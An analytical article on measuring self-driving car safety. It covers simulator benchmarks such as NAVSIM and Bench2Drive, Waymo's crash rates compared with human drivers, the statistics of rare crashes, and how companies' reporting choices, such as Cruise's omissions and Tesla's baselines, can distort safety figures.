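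NAVSIM's developers also removed easy scenes. On the full dataset, a car that held its speed and direction scored 79%, against 91% for human drivers. The developers discarded scenes where that car scored above 80% and scenes where the human scored below 80%, which was often due to labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, that car scored 22% and humans scored 95%. Some of the car's drop was inevitable, because the developers had used the same simple strategy to decide which scenes to remove. Still, the filtering removes most of what a system could gain by continuing as before.

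NAVSIM is still an open-loop benchmark, since the system never has to respond to the results of its own plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version that comes closer to a closed loop. It adds artificial views from positions near the recorded one to test whether a system can recover after going slightly off course. The original version is also becoming less useful for distinguishing good systems. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6, almost the same as the human score. This means that the system's four-second plans are about as good as a person's by this formula, not that it drives as well as a person.

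### Which scores predict closed-loop driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems that had been through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. They compared the two sets of results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put systems in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Because a lower path error should mean better driving, a good path-error metric would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score.

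They had path error data for only seven systems and found no significant correlation. They report −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. Even the sign is uncertain, because leaving out TCP changes the correlation to about +0.37. Seven systems are too few to prove that path error is useless, but these results don't support using it to choose between different designs.

Path error may be more useful among models of the same type. Wang and colleagues cite a technical report from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one type of model grew. The relationship did not hold across different types of model.

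NAVSIM's overall score did much better. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90. Wang and colleagues also tested most of its parts separately:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with driving score, eight systems |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

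Progress predicts good driving better than avoiding collisions does, partly because the eight systems differed more on progress. Their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3, whereas their scores for avoiding collisions ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, too little variation to help much in identifying the best system.

The driving score also rewards progress, because it starts from the percentage of the route that the car completes. For example, a system called SafeDrive had the best results of the eight on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and ranked third on NAVSIM overall, but it came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses points to penalties for slow driving, but the version of the driving score in their eight-system comparison leaves out those penalties. More likely, cautious cars get stuck and fail to finish.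 Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between speed relative to traffic and driving score in their own eight systems, which they attribute to slow or stalled cars leaving routes incomplete.

The sample is too small to rank the individual measures reliably. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for avoiding collisions. Removing SafeDrive alone raises the collision figure from 0.45 to about 0.67. The systems also differ in their sensors, size and training data, and the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

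Even a much larger sample would only show which measures predict the Bench2Drive score. If a different closed-loop test gave less credit for finishing the route and larger penalties for collisions, avoiding collisions might be the better predictor.

### What the simulator still gets wrong

According to Jia and colleagues, anyone designing a driving test must choose between real recordings, which have realistic images but don't react to the system's driving, and simulators, which react but have cartoonish images. A system could do badly in the simulator CARLA because the images are unfamiliar, or do well because it has learned details of CARLA's graphics that real streets lack.

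Newer simulators are designed to combine the realism of recordings with closed-loop testing, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, which uses neural networks to generate photorealistic sensor data for such tests. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions so that the car can leave the original path and still receive plausible images. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, however, HUGSIM's score is still based on the path the system planned rather than the one the car drove.

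Better images don't make the other road users behave more realistically. In one common method, available in the nuPlan simulator, simulated cars follow the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed to the car ahead. Real drivers also hesitate, wave each other through and make mistakes. If simulated drivers always brake in time, a system can cut in front of them without crashing. If they never make room, a system that merges well among real drivers might get stuck.

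Bench2Drive gives all 44 of its scenarios equal weight, so making way for an emergency vehicle counts as much as an ordinary lane change, although most drivers change lanes far more often. This helps expose a system's weaknesses, but a success rate of 86% on these routes is a poor guide to how often a car would get into trouble on an ordinary journey. The official training data cover the same 44 scenarios, so developers can prepare for every type of problem in the test, while real roads also present problems that nobody has listed. *DriveE2E* (2025) instead rebuilds real intersections in CARLA, with traffic that roadside sensors recorded there. This makes the situations more typical of those places, but it covers only intersections that have the sensors.

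NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are both artificial tests, so the correlation of 0.90 does not show how well simulated scores predict real driving. NAVSIM's developers also found that their score agreed with closed-loop results much better than path error did, but those results came from the nuPlan simulator, which uses a similar scoring formula. Jia and colleagues warn that a system that does well in simulation could still fail on the road because of rare situations or unexpected human behaviour, and they intend Bench2Drive to complement road testing. To check whether a simulated score predicts safety, researchers would need simulated scores for several systems that have also driven enough on public roads for their crash rates to be compared.

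## What do crash counts on public roads measure, and how much driving do they need?

A crash rate is a fleet's number of crashes divided by the miles it drives. The streets, the other drivers and the injuries are all real, so this is about as realistic as a driving metric gets. To tell whether a rate is good, researchers compare it with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. The comparison needs a crash count and a mileage for both the fleet and the human drivers, and all four numbers depend on choices about what to include.

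A human crash rate can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and only the vehicle count is comparable with a driverless fleet's rate. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each car had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's rate is calculated the second way, because the operator counts every crash its cars are in but only its own cars' miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would therefore look worse than human drivers if it were compared with the 1.9 figure, even though its rate is lower than the comparable human rate of 3.3.

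### The federal reporting order

Most of what outsiders know about driverless crashes comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving, mainly so that the agency can find defects and order recalls. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

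NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes from 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or ends with a vehicle being towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The order applies if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it still covers crashes where the system switches off just before impact.

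Suppose a driver taps the bumper of a stopped robotaxi and does $300 of damage. The operator had to report this before the June 2025 change, but no longer does. If the robotaxi taps the other car, the operator still has to report it. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 without any improvement in the driving, and a graph that spans that date mixes two definitions of a crash.

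The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the others. NHTSA warns that its public charts may count a crash twice when several companies report it.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

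In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published a detailed comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with every report on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the crashes they could fairly compare with police records.

| What remained after each step | Number |
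|---|---|
| Reports that companies filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the system driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars without a human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same crash. For example, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both filed reports on Cruise's cars. The researchers then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They excluded two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

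The largest cut, from 736 crashes to 159, relied on the researchers' judgement. For each crash, they read the company's description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They ignored damage to expensive sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them, and always counted an airbag deployment as reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They kept 80 crashes that a person would have reported and 79 that a person might have reported, and removed 577 that a person wouldn't have.

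Some reports in the federal data mention police involvement, which gives a partial check on these judgements. Police involvement appears in 68% of the crashes that the researchers classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The percentages fall in the expected order, but the categories clearly don't match what people actually report.

To estimate the human crash rate, Teoh and colleagues divided police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, from roughly the same years as Waymo's data, by federal estimates of miles driven. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's cars had 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, a rate 68% lower (a ratio of 0.32).

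The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so billions more miles of human driving would hardly narrow the interval. A count typically varies at random by about its square root, here 8, so a 95% margin is about 16 crashes, or 25% of the total.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
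|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. In San Francisco the interval is about 1.0 to 2.3, so the evidence of an improvement there is much weaker than in Phoenix.

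The mix of cities also differs in the overall figure, since Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of human drivers' miles. This doesn't matter much, because at the human crash rate for each city, Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles, three times as many as they actually had.

These counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 28 happened while the Waymo car was stopped, and the researchers thought the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor in only 10. Even a perfect driver would have a crash rate above zero, because other people would sometimes run into the car.

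### How the definition can reverse the result

Of the 736 crashes in the sample, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, and most of those were too minor for a person to report. Counting all 372 gives a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. The table shows how the comparison changes with what counts as a crash.

| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo rate | Human crashes counted | Human rate | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
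|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| All 372 | 7.4 | Reported and unreported | about 8.3 | about 10% lower |
| The 64 that a person would or might report | 1.28 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| The 25 that a person would report | 0.50 | Police-reported | 4.06 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares nearly every bump the company reported with only the human crashes that were reported to police. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. The second row adjusts the IIHS data for these unreported crashes, which raises the human rate to about 8.3. The comparison is still uneven because Waymo's sensors record some contacts that human drivers would forget or never notice. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each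 vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

The third row is the most reasonable of the four, but it depends on how three researchers read short crash descriptions. To change the conclusion, they would have had to miss about two-thirds of the reportable crashes. They counted 64 of the 372 crashes as reportable, including all the doubtful ones, and Waymo would match the human rate only if the number were about 200.

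A later study, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), suggests that their error is much smaller than that. Jang had a language model apply written rules to the same kind of descriptions. On a sample matched to the IIHS one, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, to 79, its rate would still be 61% below the human one. The model was not fully reliable either, as its answer changed in about 18% of cases when Jang edited the descriptions in ways that the rules said to ignore, such as changing the operator's name.

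A rule that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement can still measure the wrong thing. Police records often note whether a vehicle needed a tow, which usually indicates serious damage. But robotaxi companies also tow cars that have little damage but can't resume driving on their own. In the federal data up to August 2026, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually the one hit.

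The results depend heavily on which tows count as a sign of severity. When Jang counted every tow, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only the other vehicle's tow counted, the sample had no serious reversing crashes left. Sideswipes between cars going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include companies that don't publish theirs. Crashes in which a car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers, whichever definition of a reportable crash Jang used. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every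 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a whole, those two numbers are about equal.

A comparison of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. A lopsided rear-end ratio could come from careful following, or from sudden braking that causes other drivers to hit the car from behind. In the IIHS rates, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than people did, and other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. If sudden braking were the main explanation, other drivers should have rear-ended Waymo's cars more often. But the two figures rest on only 2 and 13 crashes respectively, and the interval for the second just includes no difference.

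### Why 50 million miles say little about deaths

No driverless Waymo car was in a reported fatal crash during the IIHS study, but fatal crashes are so rare that human drivers might well have had the same record. In the study's data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles.

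When rare events happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the average number expected. With m = 1.1, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a clean record over this distance 33% of the time, and a fleet twice as deadly would have one about 11% of the time.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below 3/n. The three comes from e^(−3) being about 0.05, so a fleet that would average three fatal crashes has a 5% chance of having none. For 50 million miles, the limit is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, 2.7 times the human rate. Showing that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

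Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their figure was 275 million miles, and 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. It is about twice the figure above, partly because they used deaths per mile on all American roads, whereas the IIHS counted every vehicle in a fatal crash and left out motorways. The blog Driverless Future argues that they should have used fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the total to 291 million miles.

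Assuming a clean record is also optimistic, since any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. Estimating a rate to within a fraction δ of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about (1.96/δ)² events, or 96 for 20% precision. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, and concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

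More common events need far less driving. The table applies the same formula to the rates in the IIHS study. The last column assumes about 15 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles for 96 events | Time at 15 million miles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash, Waymo's rate | 1.28 | 75 million | 5 months |
| Injury crash, Waymo's rate | 0.28 | 340 million | 2 years |
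| Fatal crash, human rate | 0.022 | 4.4 billion | 24 years |

A safer fleet's crash rate takes longer to measure to the same precision, because halving the rate doubles the miles needed. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers can still be quick if the difference is large. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate is known only to within about 25%, but that is precise enough to distinguish it from a human rate three times as high.

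People most want to prevent deaths, but deaths are too rare to give a reliable rate quickly. Minor crashes are common enough, but a fleet with few of them doesn't necessarily have few deaths. As a compromise, evaluators can count injury crashes and airbag deployments, which are more common than deaths and more serious than minor crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. Waymo chose the method and calculated the results itself, but it provides the underlying data for others to check. The rates in this table are per million miles for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta combined.

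| Event | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes means about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is so large that this doesn't matter much. Even if Waymo had been lucky and the true average were nearly 9, the reduction would still be about 85%, provided the benchmark is right.

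The category combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over this distance. It would be involved in none or one only about 2% of the time, so a count that low would already be some evidence of an improvement.

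Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, very close to the IIHS researchers' 81%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the underlying rates differ. Waymo's rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times the IIHS rates, which leaves the percentage reduction almost unchanged. Its rates are higher because it counts crashes with any alleged injury, including those a person might not have reported, and raises the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes.

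The human baselines differ most in San Francisco, where the IIHS figure is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo multiplies the human rate by about 1.5 to allow for unreported crashes. That adjustment explains nearly all of the difference between the two baselines in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive. Waymo's baseline starts with the counties it serves and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes per mile. Waymo's San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own baseline, but only about 64% below the adjusted IIHS baseline.

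Waymo's baseline is the better match in principle, because a taxi in central San Francisco faces more hazards than a car in the suburbs. But it relies on a more complicated model, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 90% comes from the driving and how much from the model. Neither baseline accounts for time of day, because the available human mileage data don't record it.

Both baselines also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes them the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but less useful for judging whether robotaxis drive as well as a careful person could. Teoh and colleagues note that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a fleet "safe". Nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance claims allow a comparison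 with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found that Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% below that of all drivers and 90% below that of people driving newer cars. This suggests that better equipment explains little of the difference.

Some independent observers are not convinced that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. An expert interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2025) accepted that Waymo's cars seem no deadlier than human drivers but called it "a leap to say they're safer than humans". David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Aitken Law's *Speeding Toward the Future*, argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, and that the answer probably depends on the trip and the company. *IIHS Says Waymo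 Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an association of American insurers wants reliable data on claims and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

This caution is justified for deaths. It is harder to defend for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo has driven, because the IIHS and Waymo found large reductions with different methods and baselines. The two studies are not fully independent, however, since both use Waymo's mileage and the crash reports it files. Zipper is also right about companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 possibly reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, but without a published mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that was many for the distance they drove.

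### Crash rates and ImageNet accuracy

A model that labels 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly makes 10,000 mistakes, enough to measure its error rate to within about 2% of its value. A developer can run the test in minutes at little cost. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles to accumulate 64 crashes, some of which injured people, and that count measures the crash rate only to within 25% of its value.

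| | ImageNet accuracy | Crash rate on public roads |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one useful result | Minutes | Months for minor crashes, decades for deaths |
| Cost | A little computing | Running a fleet, and the harm from its crashes |
| Errors behind the result | About 10,000 | 64 in the IIHS study |
| 95% margin, relative to the error rate | About 2% | About 25% |
| What one error means | A wrong label, serious or not | A real collision, whoever caused it |

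The difference matters most when a developer wants to know whether a change helped. On ImageNet, an improvement from 80% to 81% is about four times the standard error of the difference between two models, even if their mistakes are unrelated. A software update that cut Waymo's police-reportable crashes by 10% would lower them from 1.28 to 1.15 per million miles. The old and new versions would each have to drive about 570 million miles to give a 50% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual threshold of statistical significance. That is more than twice the distance all of Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026.

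Waymo's published crash rates pool many software versions, whereas an ImageNet score measures a single model. The rates therefore describe the fleet's past performance better than that of the latest release.

The same slowness makes a crash rate hard to overfit by repeated testing. ImageNet researchers could test thousands of models on the same images, but a company gets only a few informative readings of its crash rate a year. Each reading also comes from new miles, in traffic that no earlier version drove in. The test-set gap should therefore be close to zero. There is no distribution gap on the streets where the cars already work, though one could open when a company moves to motorways or to a city with snow. The construct gap remains, because a crash count depends on the definition of a crash and does not account for fault.

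Companies still have to decide every week which version of the software to keep, and they can't use crash rates to do it. Waymo evaluates each new release with other methods, including simulated driving, before putting it on the road, and later uses the crash record to check that those methods worked. Developers therefore do most of their tuning against faster, more artificial measures, which they can overfit in the usual ways. A rise in crashes might eventually reveal the overfitting, but only after the cars had driven millions of miles among the public.

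## How can a real-world safety measure be gamed?

A company can make its published crash rate look better without making its cars any safer. It can hardly overfit the rate by repeated testing, because each measurement takes months of new driving. But it has some control over all three numbers in a safety comparison, which are the count of events, the miles driven and the human rate used as a baseline. It can record fewer events, drive where crashes are less likely or less harmful, or choose a human rate that makes its own look good.

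A real-world safety measure can be gamed even if companies aren't dishonest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the trouble often starts when people compare systems using data that regulators collect for monitoring.

### Changing what gets recorded

California's disengagement reports are a good example. From 2014, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how often the technology failed or a safety driver behind the wheel had to take over. Outsiders often used miles per disengagement to judge how advanced a company's technology was.

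Under the rule, a takeover counted if safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule didn't define "immediate" or "safe operation", and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that it was too imprecise to produce uniform and complete reports. So the count depended partly on each company's instructions to its drivers.

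Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they take over 100 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 20 times. The second company reports 5,000 miles per disengagement and the first reports 1,000, even though the second company's tests are more dangerous. Its drivers will sometimes wait too long. A company could also rerun each takeover in a simulator and report only those that would have ended in a collision, which would leave out some very near misses.

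The companies themselves criticised the metric. In 2020, Waymo wrote that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's abilities, as Claims Journal reported in *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, even though Cruise's own miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt explains that safety drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car would have coped.

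California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which ran the scheme, likewise describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving from testing to deployment. In 2024, Waymo's driverless cars alone drove about 18.5 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

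The state adopted new rules in April 2026 that replace disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as covering precautionary and routine takeovers. That description is broader than the rule's own wording, which suggests the wording was unclear.

According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage, although some provisions take effect later than others. A company must report a system failure when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over. The company still has to judge whether the driver was reacting to a malfunction or just being careful.

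Counting hard braking requires less judgement. The DMV proposed counting each time a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A developer could still lower this count by making the car brake slightly more gently, but that would be dangerous when a child runs into the road.

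### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) declared that a Cruise manager had phoned on 3 October and said the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". The analyst already knew about the crash from the newspapers.

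Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to NHTSA, the federal regulator. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA the full video on a call, but technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing. They sent the agency a copy that day. However, Cruise never corrected the written report, and it omitted the dragging again in a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

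The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and amended four other crash reports that had lacked detail. The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

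The crash would have added one to Cruise's crash count with or without the dragging, but omitting the dragging hid a serious fault in the software. Without that detail, the crash looks like one that a human driver caused and a robotaxi tried to avoid.

### Missing details and missing miles

Companies can also withhold details openly by asking NHTSA to black out parts of a report as confidential business information. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues relied on crash descriptions to decide which crashes to count. Nearly all of those descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely.

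According to Electrek, Tesla was the only company to black out the full description of every crash involving its automated driving system, until it released all 17 descriptions in 2026. Most of those crashes turned out not to be the system's fault, so the secrecy had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator had been driving in at least two cases. In one of them, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence, but someone who only counted crashes would blame the software. Tesla still blacks out most of its reports on crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

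Late reports cause a similar problem. In a September 2025 letter, NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened an inquiry because many of the company's crash reports were submitted several months or more after the crashes. A recent crash rate calculated before those reports arrived would have been too low.

No national rule requires companies to report mileage either. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators urge NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage and fleet size. NHTSA describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects rather than a basis for comparing companies. However, its settlement with Cruise required that company to report its mileage, its number of vehicles and whether they had drivers, which shows that NHTSA can get these figures.

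### Choosing the exposure

Even with complete records, a crash rate depends on where and when the cars drive. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles on quiet streets and five on busy ones. If it splits its miles evenly, its overall rate is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 crashes per million miles

If it moves to 90% quiet streets, the rate becomes

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

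The rate has fallen by more than half, though the software is the same. Conversely, a company that expands into harder areas can see its rate rise while its software improves. In the Jalopnik article, Vogt accused companies of limiting disengagements by avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians and restricting where passengers could get in and out.

Researchers can correct for selection only if they know how many miles were driven on each type of road. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways but could not match the remaining roads by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (police records gave no limit for another 24% of the human drivers' crashes). This suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared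 with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may also have driven more at night. Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody has the matching mileage, so we can't tell from these percentages which group was more likely to crash in a given setting.

A driverless fleet can also have fewer injuries because fewer people are in its cars. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Twenty-five of those 31 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) that involved a car with people in it.

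If the empty cars had been as likely as the occupied ones to be in a crash that caused more than property damage, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would take it from 0.28 to about 0.39 per million miles, which is 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. This estimate is crude, since empty and occupied cars may have different kinds of crashes, but it suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

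Teoh and colleagues call the effect a statistical bias but add that having fewer people at risk may reasonably count as a benefit. I think this is right when measuring how many people robotaxis injure. But empty cars should make no difference to a measure of how well the cars avoid crashes, so a count of all crashes is better for that purpose.

The benefit shrinks if empty cars add traffic. According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, one report found that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. If a fleet drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it has twice as many injury crashes per passenger trip as you would expect from its rate per mile. Doubling Waymo's rate of 0.28 would still leave it well below the human rate of 1.49. But a company could lower its rate per mile without making anyone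 safer by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night.

### Choosing the comparison

Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, show how much a safety comparison depends on the figure used for human drivers. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's finance chief has reportedly described cars on FSD as "10x safer" than those that people drive themselves. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), the company now claims nine times fewer major collisions.

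In the letter published by Senator Markey's office, the senators list several faults in the method, relying mainly on a Reuters investigation. Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with American crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, many of which were milder. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older.

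The timing rule could also matter. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a dangerous position and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. Tesla's data may also miss crashes that destroy the car's communication equipment, and these tend to be severe.

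Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's own figures from February 2026, which show how much the two groups differ before FSD has any effect.

| Who was driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |
| People driving Teslas without active safety features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
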